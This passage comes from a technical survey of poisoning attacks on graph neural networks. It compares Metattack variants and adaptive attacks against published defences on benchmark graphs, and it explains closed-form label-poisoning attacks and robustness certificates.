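| Complete | 67.23 | 57.55 | 68.06 | 73.77 |
| Ordinary KL instead of reverse KL | 74.95 | 67.35 | 74.99 | 78.58 |
| Soft labels fixed from the start | 68.37 | 61.48 | 72.42 | 76.32 |
| New predictions, but no teacher updates | 69.84 | 58.98 | 71.24 | 76.10 |

The choice of divergence matters most. With ordinary KL, soft labels and a changing teacher make the attack only 0.3 points stronger than Meta-Self on Cora and 1 to 3 points stronger on the other graphs. Keeping the labels fixed weakens the attack by 1.1 points on Cora, about the size of the standard deviation, and by up to 4.4 points on PolBlogs. Stale labels therefore seem to be a real problem, but a smaller one than the wasted budget that GraD had already addressed.

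### The attacks side by side at a 5% budget

Peng and Xu ran all the attacks in the next table themselves, using the original code and recommended settings. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over ten training runs of each victim. The graph attention network (GAT) differs more from the GCN surrogate than a GCN victim does.

| Attack | Cora GCN | Cora GAT | Citeseer GCN | Citeseer GAT | PolBlogs GCN | PolBlogs GAT | Cora-ML GCN | Cora-ML GAT |
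|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.75 | 84.35 | 72.14 | 73.25 | 95.24 | 95.40 | 85.62 | 85.55 |
| DICE | 82.36 | 83.27 | 71.58 | 72.33 | 88.99 | 90.58 | 84.50 | 84.07 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 83.71 | 83.98 | 72.38 | 72.75 | 93.16 | 93.28 | 85.67 | 85.97 |
| PGD, margin | 80.49 | 82.11 | 69.97 | 72.54 | 85.70 | 86.11 | 83.41 | 83.21 |
| Meta-Self | 75.22 | 80.62 | 68.34 | 73.09 | 77.59 | 88.24 | 80.60 | 82.25 |
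| AtkSE | 77.15 | 83.62 | 65.15 | 72.58 | 75.98 | 85.97 | 75.40 | 76.87 |
| GraD | 69.50 | 79.67 | 60.46 | 71.61 | 74.40 | 85.44 | 79.88 | 82.46 |
| Metacon-S | 76.77 | 79.68 | 67.26 | 69.73 | 74.02 | 82.47 | 78.58 | 80.46 |
| Metacon-D | 76.88 | 79.62 | 65.38 | 67.88 | 76.42 | 84.83 | 78.83 | 80.95 |
| MetaDist | 67.23 | 78.59 | 57.55 | 66.60 | 68.06 | 75.63 | 73.77 | 76.83 |

Accuracy is lowest under MetaDist in every column. On Cora, MetaDist lowered the GCN's accuracy by 15.5 points, about twice as much as Meta-Self did. Against GCNs, its lead over the best competing attack is 1.6 to 2.9 points on the citation graphs and 6.0 points on PolBlogs.

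The attacks do much less damage when the victim is a GAT. MetaDist lowered the GAT's accuracy by 5.8 points on Cora and 6.7 on Citeseer, less than half the GCN's drop. GraD's effect depends even more on the victim. On Citeseer it lowered the GCN's accuracy by 11.7 points and the GAT's by only 1.6. Both versions of Metacon harmed the GAT more than GraD did on Citeseer, so the flips that Yoon and colleagues' loss selects may transfer better to another architecture even though they harm the GCN less. Against GATs on Cora-ML, MetaDist and AtkSE are tied.

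PGD with cross-entropy left the GCN slightly more accurate on Cora than no attack, and it had no measurable effect on Citeseer or Cora-ML. Yoon and colleagues found the same on Cora. Mujkanovic and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks with fixed weights remain surprisingly effective after retraining. The attack loss may partly explain the difference, since PGD with a margin loss did more damage on every graph in the table.

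Peng and Xu also tested the poisoned graphs on three defended models. ProGNN, which cleans the graph while it trains, kept 78.67% accuracy on Cora and 85.61% on PolBlogs, well above the undefended GCN. MetaDist was still the strongest attack they tried, but none of the attacks used knowledge of the defence, as an adaptive attack would.

On Cora and PolBlogs, MetaDist's lead grew as the budget rose from 1% to 10%. Peng and Xu attribute this to the changing teacher, which is plausible because old labels should matter more after more flips. But they tested MetaDist without teacher updates only at the 5% budget, so the reverse KL divergence could equally be responsible.

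### The same attacks measured by other groups

Different groups report conflicting results for several of these attacks. The next table shows how much further each attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora than Meta-Self did in the same set of experiments, in percentage points, at a 5% budget. A negative number means the attack was weaker than Meta-Self.

| Attack | First reported | Yoon and colleagues' rerun | Peng and Xu's rerun |
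|---|---|---|---|
| AtkSE | +2.1 | −2.6 | −1.9 |
| GraD | +4.4 | +0.1 | +5.7 |
| Metacon-D | +1.6 | – | −1.7 |
| MetaDist | +8.0 | – | – |

AtkSE and Metacon-D lost their advantage on Cora when another group ran them, but they did better on other graphs. In Peng and Xu's experiments, AtkSE beat Meta-Self by 5.2 points on Cora-ML and 3.2 on Citeseer, and Metacon-D beat it by 1 to 3 points on all three remaining graphs. GraD matched its original result in one rerun and showed no gain in the other, where its accuracy varied by 2.4 points between runs.

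Differences in the data may explain some of this. Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected component of each graph and set aside 10% of the nodes for validation, while the main GraD experiments used the whole graphs and had no separate validation set. But a correction that depends on such details is hard to recommend in general. Changing the attack loss has the best record, with gains over Meta-Self of more than 4 points on Cora in two of three sets of experiments, and it adds almost no computation to the attack. MetaDist's gain is larger, but Peng and Xu measured it themselves.

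The four graphs in these comparisons have at most about 3,300 nodes each. To attack larger graphs, Yoon and colleagues divided them into subgraphs of at most 3,000 nodes, attacked each separately and copied all the flips into the full graph. On a graph of 231,443 Reddit posts, they flipped 0.05% of the edges, or about one edge for every 40 nodes. The GCN's accuracy fell from 95.17% to 95.04% with Metattack and to 94.94% with Metacon-D, while Metacon-S ran out of memory.

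## Attacks on defended and newer models, 2022–2026

In all of these attacks, the attacker chooses flips using an undefended surrogate, even when researchers then test the poisoned graph on a defended victim. An attacker who knows the defence can instead include it in the inner problem and look for flips that still work against it. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues built such adaptive attacks against seven published defences.

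### The inner problem with a defence inside it

A defended victim may clean the graph before training, add terms to the training loss or combine neighbours in a different way. Let $D(A')$ be the graph that the GNN receives after any cleaning, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}$ the loss that the defended model minimises. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(D(A'), \theta^*(A')\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(A') \in \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}\left(D(A'), \theta\right).$$

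The meta-gradient has to pass through the cleaning step $D$ as well as the training steps, which often causes problems. If $D$ deletes an edge outright, a small change to that edge has no effect, so its gradient is zero. Other kinds of cleaning have gradients that are too unstable to use.

Two of the seven defences filter edges. Before training, Jaccard-GCN removes edges between nodes whose features are too dissimilar. For two papers, the Jaccard similarity is the number of words that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. Attackers tend to connect dissimilar nodes, so the filter should remove many of their insertions. GNNGuard filters before each layer of the network. It computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of each pair of connected nodes, drops the edge if the similarity is below 0.1, and reweights the remaining edges.

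SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the components with the $r$ largest singular values. These components capture the graph's broad structure, while Nettack's flips mostly affect finer detail.

ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the GCN's weights. It starts from the poisoned graph and alternates between updating $\theta$ and updating $S$, using an objective of the form

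$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(S,\theta) + \beta_1\|S-A'\|_F^2 + \beta_2\,R(S,X) + \beta_3\|S\|_* + \beta_4\|S\|_1.$$

The $\beta_1$ term keeps $S$ close to the graph the victim received. $R$ is small when connected nodes have similar features. The nuclear norm $\|S\|_*$ (the sum of the singular values) favours a low rank, and the last term favours few edges. The attacker influences $S$ only through its initial value and the $\beta_1$ term.

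Soft-Median-GDC changes how a node combines its neighbours. One extreme neighbour can easily move a mean. For example, the mean of 1, 1, 1 and −9 is −1.5, but their median is 1. The defence uses a differentiable version of the median that gives less weight to neighbours far from the neighbourhood's median. It also replaces each node's neighbours with the 64 nodes that score highest on a random-walk measure of closeness.

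The other two defences are RGCN and GRAND. RGCN represents each node by a mean and a variance and gives less weight to features with high variance. GRAND trains on copies of the data with some nodes' features removed at random, and penalises predictions that differ between copies.

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues chose these seven from a survey of 49 defences, usually taking the most cited one in each category. They left out adversarial training. Under poisoning, the defender would train on perturbations of an already poisoned graph, which might even reinforce the attack. An adaptive attacker would also have to unroll a training run that itself contains many attacks.

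### Why transferred flips overstate robustness

Researchers usually test a defence by running Nettack or Metattack against an undefended GCN and then training the defended model on the result. Write $A'_{\text{GCN}}$ for that graph and $F(A')$ for the attack loss of the defended model after training on $A'$. Then

$$F(A'_{\text{GCN}}) \le \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} F(A').$$

A transfer test measures the left side, while a claim of robustness concerns the right side. The gap can be large because of how researchers design defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that researchers often study the edge flips made by a single attack, find a property that separates them from clean edges, and filter on that property. An attacker who knows the filter searches among the edges that pass it.

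Suppose an attacker can insert only one edge. The most harmful choice joins two papers with no words in common, and another, nearly as harmful, joins two papers that share a few. A transferred attack inserts the first edge, which Jaccard-GCN then deletes. An adaptive attack takes the defense into account and inserts the second edge, which Jaccard-GCN keeps.

Bypassing Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work. Gradient-based attacks needed no change, because the edges that Jaccard-GCN deletes have zero gradient and the attacks ignore them. The resulting flips joined nodes of different classes as often as flips against a plain GCN did, so similar words in two nodes are a poor sign that the edge between them is harmless.

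Attacking GNNGuard required more care because the similarities it uses to filter edges change with the graph and the model's weights. The attacker has to turn off the filtering threshold while computing gradients, so that every candidate edge gets a gradient, and turn it back on for the final test.

### Flips that survive a low-rank approximation

SVD-GCN took about three days to break. Flips from Nettack fail against it because the approximation mostly removes them, and the gradient of the singular vectors is too unstable to guide a search for better ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore avoid differentiating the approximation. They write the poisoned graph as $A + \delta A$ and estimate

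$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}), \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top.$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the leading singular vectors of the clean graph. $P$ projects onto the space they span. Its diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change in the direction of node $i$ the projection keeps. If $P_{ii}=0.9$ and $P_{jj}=0.7$, the attacker estimates that the projection keeps 80% of a flip between $i$ and $j$.

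The diagonal entries of $P$ add up to the rank $r$. With a rank of 50 and 2,485 nodes, their average is 0.02, so a flip between two typical nodes loses about 98% of its strength. But the leading singular vectors have a few large entries, mostly for nodes with many edges, and flips between those nodes keep almost all of their strength. The adaptive attacks found such flips and mainly connected nodes of very high degree.

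The attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 24% when it poisoned 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% when it was used for evasion with 5%. Random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. The defence thus made the model much easier to attack, because it gave extra influence to a small group of nodes.

SVD-GCN's developers had already tried their own adaptive attack. It did far less damage even though it could make fractional changes throughout the matrix, so an attack designed with knowledge of a defence can still be weak.

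### Meta-PGD

Metattack and PGD each solve half of the problem. Metattack accounts for training but commits to one flip at a time, while PGD adjusts all flips together but holds the weights fixed. Meta-PGD, which Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced, applies projected gradient steps to the meta-gradient:

$$P^{(t)} = \Pi_\Delta\left(P^{(t-1)} + \alpha_t \nabla_{P}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(A+P^{(t-1)},\; \theta_T(A+P^{(t-1)})\right)\right).$$

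Here $P$ contains the fractional changes to the adjacency matrix, $\theta_T$ are the weights after $T$ unrolled training steps on the changed graph, and $\Pi_\Delta$ is the projection onto the budget. After the last iteration, the attacker samples the final flips as in PGD.

Moving all the changes together helps when flips depend on one another. Take the earlier example in which one flip raises the loss by 3 and two others by 2 each, but by 8 if the attacker makes both. With $x$, $y$ and $z$ as the three flip probabilities, the loss is

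$$3x + 2y + 2z + 4yz.$$

A greedy attacker with a budget of two chooses $x$ and then one of the others, for a total of 5. Gradient ascent from zero also raises $x$ fastest at first. But the gradient for $y$ is $2+4z$, so once $y$ and $z$ pass 0.25, they grow faster than $x$. When the sum reaches the budget, the projection reduces the probability of $x$, and the search ends with the better pair, $y$ and $z$.

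In their experiments, Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not against every model. It can stall when it starts from an unchanged graph, so the researchers often started it from a perturbed graph that had succeeded against another model. Like PGD, it optimizes over fractional edges, so the attack's effect can change when these are converted to real edges. Meta-PGD's surrogate also trains on the fractional graph, rather than only predicting on it.

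Meta-PGD and Metattack need comparable amounts of computation. Meta-PGD used 200 iterations, each with a full unrolled training run, regardless of the budget. Metattack needs one such training run per flip, or about 250 for a 5% budget on the graph tested. However, running Metattack once also produces the poisoned graphs for all smaller budgets, whereas Meta-PGD has to be run again for each.

The more complicated defences required further adjustments to the attack. For ProGNN, the attackers dropped the nuclear norm from their copy of the training run because it is not differentiable, and started Meta-PGD from a graph poisoned to attack a plain GCN. For GRAND, that starting point was not good enough, so they used a graph poisoned to attack ProGNN. They also reduced GRAND's random copies to one per training step to save memory. They always ran the final test on the complete defence.

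### One measure for all budgets

A defence that looks good at a 2% budget may look poor at 10%. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore ran global attacks with budgets of up to 15% of the edges and plotted the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget $b$ as a curve $c(b)$. If an attack with a smaller budget had lowered accuracy further, they used that result for the larger budget too, so the curve never rises.

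They then measure the area between the curve and the accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$ of a neural network that ignores the edges:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right)\,db.$$

RAUC stands for relative area under the curve, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to $a_{\text{MLP}}$. Beyond that budget, the defender would do better to ignore the graph. RAUC is scaled so that 0% corresponds to the network without edges and 100% to perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, the ordinary area under the curve is used instead.

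Suppose a defended model has 84% accuracy on the clean graph, a network that uses no edges has 60%, and the defended model's accuracy falls linearly as the attack budget grows. If a transferred attack lowers accuracy to 60% at a 10% budget, the unscaled area between the accuracy curve and the 60% line is ½ × 10 × 24 = 120. If an adaptive attack does so at a 6% budget, the area is 72, which is 40% less. At a 5% budget, accuracy would be 72% under the transferred attack and 64% under the adaptive one, so the 40% reduction in RAUC corresponds to a difference of 8 percentage points at that budget, not 40.

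### What the adaptive attacks found

The experiments used Citeseer and a graph labelled Cora-ML, each split five times into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. The graph labelled Cora-ML has 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 features, so it is not the Cora-ML of Zügner and Günnemann. Its features match those of Cora, which suggests that it is Cora's largest connected component.

On average, adaptive attacks lowered the area measures by 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% average covers both evasion and poisoning, and both single-node and global attacks, so it isn't an estimate for global poisoning alone.

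Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, with GRAND stronger on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. These comparisons cover both poisoning and evasion. For global poisoning alone, the most damaging attacks were Metattack with plain gradient descent and Meta-PGD, which attack training directly. For single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues computed evasion attacks and retrained on the changed graphs instead of attacking training directly, so those poisoning results may still overstate robustness.

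The researchers tuned the defences to withstand the adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, so poor tuning does not explain the poor results. They tuned the plain GCN as well. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and they argue that the bound is probably tighter for the GCN because several groups have attacked it for years. The defences may therefore be weaker relative to the GCN than the comparison suggests.

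Part of the 40% may come from how they selected the attacks. For each budget, the non-adaptive result uses the graph that most damaged a GCN, while the adaptive result uses the graph that most damaged the defence itself. That graph was chosen after seeing the results of all attempts, including graphs made for other defences, which favours the adaptive side. However, the graphs made for other defences usually added little, and a failure like SVD-GCN's is far too large for selection to explain.

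They also report that models with higher clean accuracy were more robust, whereas accuracy and robustness often conflict in image classifiers. The measure favours this result because a model with higher clean accuracy starts with a larger area above the network without edges.

The same pattern appeared in the single run on ogbn-arxiv. A cosine-similarity filter gave some protection against transferred flips, but the filtered model did slightly worse than a plain GCN under an adaptive attack.

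### Flips that work for only one random seed

ProGNN could look robust for a different reason, which is that it depends strongly on the random seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that flips transferred from PGD were effective only if the victim used the attacker's seed. This may be because ProGNN learns its graph along with its weights, so a different seed can produce a different cleaned graph, which may not keep the same flips.

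Using several models with different seeds largely solved the problem. Training ProGNN many times is slow, so the attackers also left the nuclear norm out of these auxiliary models, and this did not weaken the attack.

The finding concerns evasion attacks transferred to poisoning, not attacks that unroll training. It still matters for testing defences, because a transferred attack can fail merely by overfitting to one set of weights. GRAND posed the opposite problem. New random copies of the data at every iteration made the gradients too noisy, so the attackers had to keep the same seed throughout the optimisation.

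### How much would a real attacker know?

Few attackers know which defence a victim uses, let alone its settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept this and agree that it makes transferred attacks relevant to security. A company that keeps its model secret may be safer in practice than the results of adaptive attacks imply.

But an attacker can do better than transferring an attack from a plain GCN without knowing the exact defence. The researchers tried the strongest global attacks made for each model on all the others. The attack made for a model was the most effective against it in 15 of 16 cases, but attacks made for other models, particularly ProGNN, also worked well against many defences. For poisoning, the graphs made for RGCN and ProGNN were together nearly as effective against every model as those from the strongest pair of sources. An attacker could therefore prepare graphs against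 a few well-known defences and choose among them.

This is also the idea behind the collection of poisoned graphs that they released as a "unit test". A new defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case, but one that passes may still not be robust. For example, if SVD-GCN were new and the collection contained no graphs made to attack it, it would pass part of the test, even though it was the weakest model in the study.

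### Defences tested since then

Only some later work has taken up this criticism. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) seeks provable guarantees because empirical defences "were soon broken by adaptive attacks". But papers still commonly use results on transferred attacks as evidence of robustness. For example, *Personalized Layer Selection for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a training method that chooses, for each node, how much of the surrounding neighbourhood the model uses. It reports up to 30 points more accuracy than a standard GCN on poisoned graphs, but the flips came from Metattack run against a surrogate GCN. An attacker who knew about the selection could try to corrupt it instead.

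*GPromptShield* (2026) proposes a defence for models that adapt to new tasks through learned prompts, and evaluates it with the unit test. It reports that the collection has about 2,700 graphs from Cora-ML and Citeseer, with budgets from 0% to 15% and both poisoning and evasion attacks. This is a harder test than Metattack alone, but none of the graphs were designed to attack the new defence.

*RGDM* (2026) tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it. The defence uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce additional graph structure, then selects edges from it and trains a GNN on the augmented graph. In one test, Metattack changed 25% of the edges after the augmentation, just before training. SG-GSR, a robust GNN, still did 3.9% better on Citeseer with RGDM than without it.

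That attacker has an unusual advantage because the defence has no chance to clean up the flips. But the test leaves out the diffusion model, which a real poisoning attacker could try to mislead by changing the original graph. In another *RGDM* experiment, the attack includes more of the defence by differentiating through a softened version of the edge selection. The paper limits its conclusion to the tested attacks at this budget.

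Defences against label poisoning raise the same issue. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) evaluates its method on earlier attacks that solve the bilevel problem with linear or kernel surrogates, so the label flips are not optimised against the new training method.

Newer attacks have made some defences look weaker, even without adapting to them. Peng and Xu computed all their flips against a GCN and then trained defended models on the resulting graphs. SimPGCN, which was not among the seven defences of 2022, is designed to preserve the similarity of node features as information spreads through the graph. The table shows accuracy in percent at a 5% budget.

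| Attack | Cora GCN | Cora RGCN | Cora ProGNN | Cora SimPGCN | PolBlogs GCN | PolBlogs RGCN | PolBlogs ProGNN | PolBlogs SimPGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.75 | 83.56 | 84.96 | 81.97 | 95.24 | 95.37 | 95.62 | 95.18 |
| Meta-Self | 75.22 | 76.93 | 81.86 | 78.57 | 77.59 | 78.03 | 94.33 | 75.18 |
| GraD | 69.50 | 73.71 | 79.94 | 78.16 | 74.40 | 74.74 | 92.18 | 73.85 |
| MetaDist | 67.23 | 71.78 | 78.67 | 76.95 | 68.06 | 68.37 | 85.61 | 67.86 |

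On PolBlogs, RGCN and SimPGCN gave essentially no protection against MetaDist. SimPGCN's failure makes sense because it works by preserving the similarity of node features, and PolBlogs has none. ProGNN did well on both graphs, but it is among the defences that lost much of their apparent robustness once attackers adapted to them. On Cora, its advantage over a plain GCN grew from 6.6 points under Meta-Self to 11.4 under MetaDist, so a stronger attack on the surrogate can make a defence look better by comparison.

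### Language models as a source of node features

Some newer victim models differ from the surrogate mainly in their node features. They use a language model to turn each paper's text into a vector, instead of recording which words the paper contains, and train an ordinary GNN on the vectors. Ma and colleagues tested 24 such models in March 2026, combining eight ways of producing the features with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE).

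Two of the eight methods, TAPE and KEA, prompt GPT-3.5 for explanations or key terms and then encode the text with a smaller language model. Three take vectors directly from large models, including LLaMA-2. The other three, including E5-Large and ModernBERT, use smaller language models trained further on the dataset. The baseline uses traditional word-based features.

The datasets were Cora, PubMed, part of an Amazon product network and part of Tape-arxiv23, a citation network of computer science papers from 2023 onwards. Tape-arxiv23 appeared after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so its answers are less likely to have been in that data.

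The researchers ran three global attacks on the edges: Metattack, DICE and PGA. PGA picks vulnerable nodes and concentrates its edge flips on them. They also ran three attacks on single nodes and three that rewrote text. All were gray-box attacks in which the attacker did not know the victim's language model or GNN, so none were adaptive. The next table gives the accuracy of the GCN versions, in percent, before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

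| Features | Cora, clean | Cora, poisoned | PubMed, clean | PubMed, poisoned | Products, clean | Products, poisoned | Tape-arxiv23, clean | Tape-arxiv23, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 81.02 | 74.60 | 86.21 | 74.12 | 65.95 | 63.78 | 57.72 | 51.03 |
| TAPE | 81.74 | 78.02 | 93.12 | 84.91 | 85.85 | 84.26 | 74.47 | 71.33 |
| E5-Large | 84.41 | 80.60 | 93.06 | 84.71 | 84.96 | 83.23 | 73.08 | 70.04 |
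| LLaMA-2 | 81.64 | 77.36 | 87.87 | 73.05 | 83.70 | 81.80 | 71.51 | 64.79 |
| ModernBERT | 77.71 | 72.39 | 90.36 | 83.56 | 83.65 | 82.05 | 70.33 | 66.32 |

TAPE and E5-Large were the most robust overall. LLaMA-2 scored slightly below the word-based features on PubMed, as did ModernBERT on Cora. Ma and colleagues report the best model's advantage on poisoned Tape-arxiv23 as 39.78%, a relative figure equal to 20.3 percentage points.

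Most of that advantage existed before the attack, because language models improved accuracy in general. On clean Tape-arxiv23, TAPE already led the word-based features by 16.8 points, so better resistance to the flips accounts for only about 3.6 points of the 20.3-point lead after the attack. On the product network, it accounts for 0.6 of 20.5 points.

The choice of GNN also mattered. With word-based features on PubMed, Metattack lowered GCN's accuracy by 12.1 points and GraphSAGE's by 5.2. GraphSAGE with TAPE lost only 0.4 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE is more robust because it keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. GraphSAGE may also differ more from the attacker's surrogate model. An adaptive attack would help to separate these explanations.

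The attack appears to have been weak. With a budget of 20% of the edges, Metattack lowered the word-based GCN's accuracy on Cora by 6.4 points, while in Peng and Xu's experiments Meta-Self lowered GCN accuracy by 7.5 points with a budget of 5%. The two studies used different GCN settings and splits, but a budget four times as large should have done considerably more damage. The models' robustness to this version of Metattack may not extend to a stronger one.

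Ma and colleagues tested whether memorised test answers explained the robustness by fine-tuning E5-Large with different amounts of test data in its training set. More overlap raised accuracy on Tape-arxiv23 under attack, but the relative loss of accuracy hardly changed, and the model kept its advantage with no overlap. They attribute the robustness to the quality of the vectors. On PubMed, TAPE and E5-Large separated the classes much more clearly than the other methods, even before the GNN used any edges. A GNN with such features depends less on the graph. They did not include a classifier that uses only the vectors, which would have shown how much the poisoned graph still contributed.

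Attacks on the text alone did less damage than attacks on the edges, but E5-Large was vulnerable to the two combined. On PubMed, adding sentence-level rewriting to Metattack lowered the accuracy of a GCN with E5-Large from 84.7% to 77.1%, while the word-based version fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%. E5-Large's lead shrank from 10.6 points to 3.7, so much of its robustness against edge flips depended on the text staying intact.

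Ma and colleagues also propose a defence that removes edges between nodes whose language-model vectors have a low cosine similarity. After Metattack on PubMed, this defence raised the accuracy of TAPE with a GCN from 84.9% to 94.2%, above the 93.1% on the clean graph. On Cora it made almost no difference. Their comparison with existing defences is less informative because their SimPGCN reached only about 40% to 43% on Cora under all three global attacks. Peng and Xu measured 77% or more, though with smaller budgets.

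The new filter works on the same principle as Jaccard-GCN and the cosine filter on ogbn-arxiv. Both looked useful until attackers used only edges that would pass them. Better vectors may make such edges harder to find, but these experiments do not test that because the attacker did not know about the filter.

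## Replacing training by its exact solution: closed forms and certificates, 2019–2026

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attacker may have searched badly. Attacks on edges cannot distinguish these cases, because they approximate training and examine only a tiny fraction of the allowed graphs. For some models, however, training has an exact solution. Substituting it into the attacker's objective, as Mei and Zhu did with the least-squares line for Lake Mendota, reduces the bilevel problem to a single level. If one can also find the global optimum of the resulting problem, a failed attack proves that no successful attack exists. Most of this work concerns changes to labels or node features, because edges enter the exact solution in a more complicated way.

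### Label propagation

The simplest case is label propagation, a classifier with no weights at all. Every labelled node keeps its label, +1 or −1, and every unlabelled node takes the average of its neighbours' values. The sign of that average is its predicted class. Let $L$ stand for the labelled nodes and $U$ for the unlabelled ones, and split the adjacency matrix $A$ and the degree matrix $D$ accordingly. If every unlabelled node has a path to a labelled one, the averages have the unique solution

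$$f_U = K y_L, \qquad K = (D_{UU} - A_{UU})^{-1} A_{UL}.$$

The matrix $K$ depends only on the graph. Its entries are never negative and each row sums to 1, so every prediction is a weighted average of the known labels. For example, in a chain of four nodes where the first has the label +1, the last has −1, and $u$ and $v$ lie between them, $u$ gets ⅔·(+1) + ⅓·(−1) = ⅓ and $v$ gets −⅓. If the attacker flips the first label, both values become −1, so $u$ changes class and $v$ does not.

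Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, treat regression and classification separately. In regression, the labels are real numbers and the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ of limited length to them. If the attacker measures damage by squared error, the goal is to maximise $\|K(y_L+\delta)-y_U\|^2$, where $y_U$ contains the true values or estimates of them. Maximising a quadratic function over a ball is a nonconvex problem, but Liu and colleagues give a gradient-based algorithm that finds the global optimum. In classification, the attacker chooses a limited number of labels to flip, so Liu and colleagues use a different algorithm.

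The classification attack raised the error to about 50%, no better than guessing, by flipping two labels in a dataset of 50,000 images of handwritten digits from two classes. Only 50 of the images were labelled. If all 50 labels had equal weight, two flips would shift each prediction by at most 0.08. The attack can therefore succeed only if a few labels have far more influence than the rest or if many predictions were already close to zero.

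*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) also bases its attack on the properties of label propagation. It argues that label poisoning is easier for the attacker, who needs neither the node features nor access to the training algorithm's internals.

### Ridge regression on two labelled nodes

A GCN has weights, so an attacker needs a formula for the trained weights as well. Cross-entropy does not provide one, but squared error does. Suppose the linearised GCN has two classes, +1 and −1, and trains by ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. With $M_L$ again containing the rows of $\hat{A}^2X$ for the labelled nodes, the trained weights are

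$$w = (M_L^\top M_L + \lambda I)^{-1} M_L^\top y.$$

In a small example, two labelled nodes have one feature each. Node 1 has the label +1 and the propagated value 1, and node 2 has the label −1 and the propagated value −0.5. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the formula reduces to $w = (y_1 - 0.5\,y_2)/1.5$, and a test node with the propagated value 0.5 gets the score $0.5w$.

| Labels of nodes 1 and 2 | Trained weight | Test score | Predicted class |
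|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 (clean) | 1.00 | 0.50 | + |
| −1, −1 (label 1 flipped) | −0.33 | −0.17 | − |
| +1, +1 (label 2 flipped) | 0.33 | 0.17 | + |
| −1, +1 (both flipped) | −1.00 | −0.50 | − |

Flipping label 1 changes the prediction but flipping label 2 does not, because node 1's larger feature gives it more influence on the weight. The attacker can work this out without training a model, because the test score is a sum of contributions from the labels, here ⅓·$y_1$ − ⅙·$y_2$, and flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. For a single test node and any budget, the exact solution is to flip the labels that most support the current prediction.

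Attacking a whole test set is harder, because a flip that pushes one node towards the wrong class may push another towards the right one. Edge flips are harder still, because a label appears only once in the formula for $w$, whereas an edge changes $M_L$, which appears both inside and outside the inverse. An edge flip can also change the test node's features.

Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski applied this approach to GNNs in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (2024). *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as replacing the training loss with a regression loss and the GCN with a kernel surrogate. It reports that a single label flip from Lingam and colleagues' work lowered a GCN's accuracy by over 17% on a smaller version of Cora-ML. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural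 Networks under Label Poisoning* lists both linear and kernel surrogates for this family of attacks, including a multi-class version. The formula is exact only for the surrogate. A victim trained with cross-entropy gets different weights, so solving the surrogate problem exactly does not prove how the attack will affect that victim.

### The neural tangent kernel

The kernel in that surrogate is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two nodes $i$ and $j$, it is

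$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\langle \nabla_\theta f_i, \nabla_\theta f_j\rangle\right],$$

the inner product of the gradients of the model's outputs at the two nodes, averaged over random starting weights. A small training step that raises the output for $j$ also changes the output for $i$, by an amount proportional to this inner product. If $Q_{ij}$ is large, whatever the model learns from one node carries over to the other.

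In an ordinary network, these inner products change as the weights change. They change less as the layers get wider, and in the limit of infinite width they stay constant throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which makes its training much easier to analyse.

The kernel already contains the graph. For a linearised GCN with one hidden layer, it is twice the inner product of the nodes' propagated features:

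$$Q = 2\,(\hat{A}^2X)(\hat{A}^2X)^\top.$$

In the earlier example with nodes a, b, c and d, the clean kernel entry for a and b is 2·1·1 = 2. Inserting the edge a–c reduces it to 2·0.37·0.62 ≈ 0.46, so a label on b has much less influence on a.

### QPCert: from a training run to a list of inequalities

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses this kernel to build QPCert, the first certificate for GNNs against poisoned node features. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction.

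The GNN has to train with the hinge loss that SVMs use, plus a penalty on the weights of the last layer:

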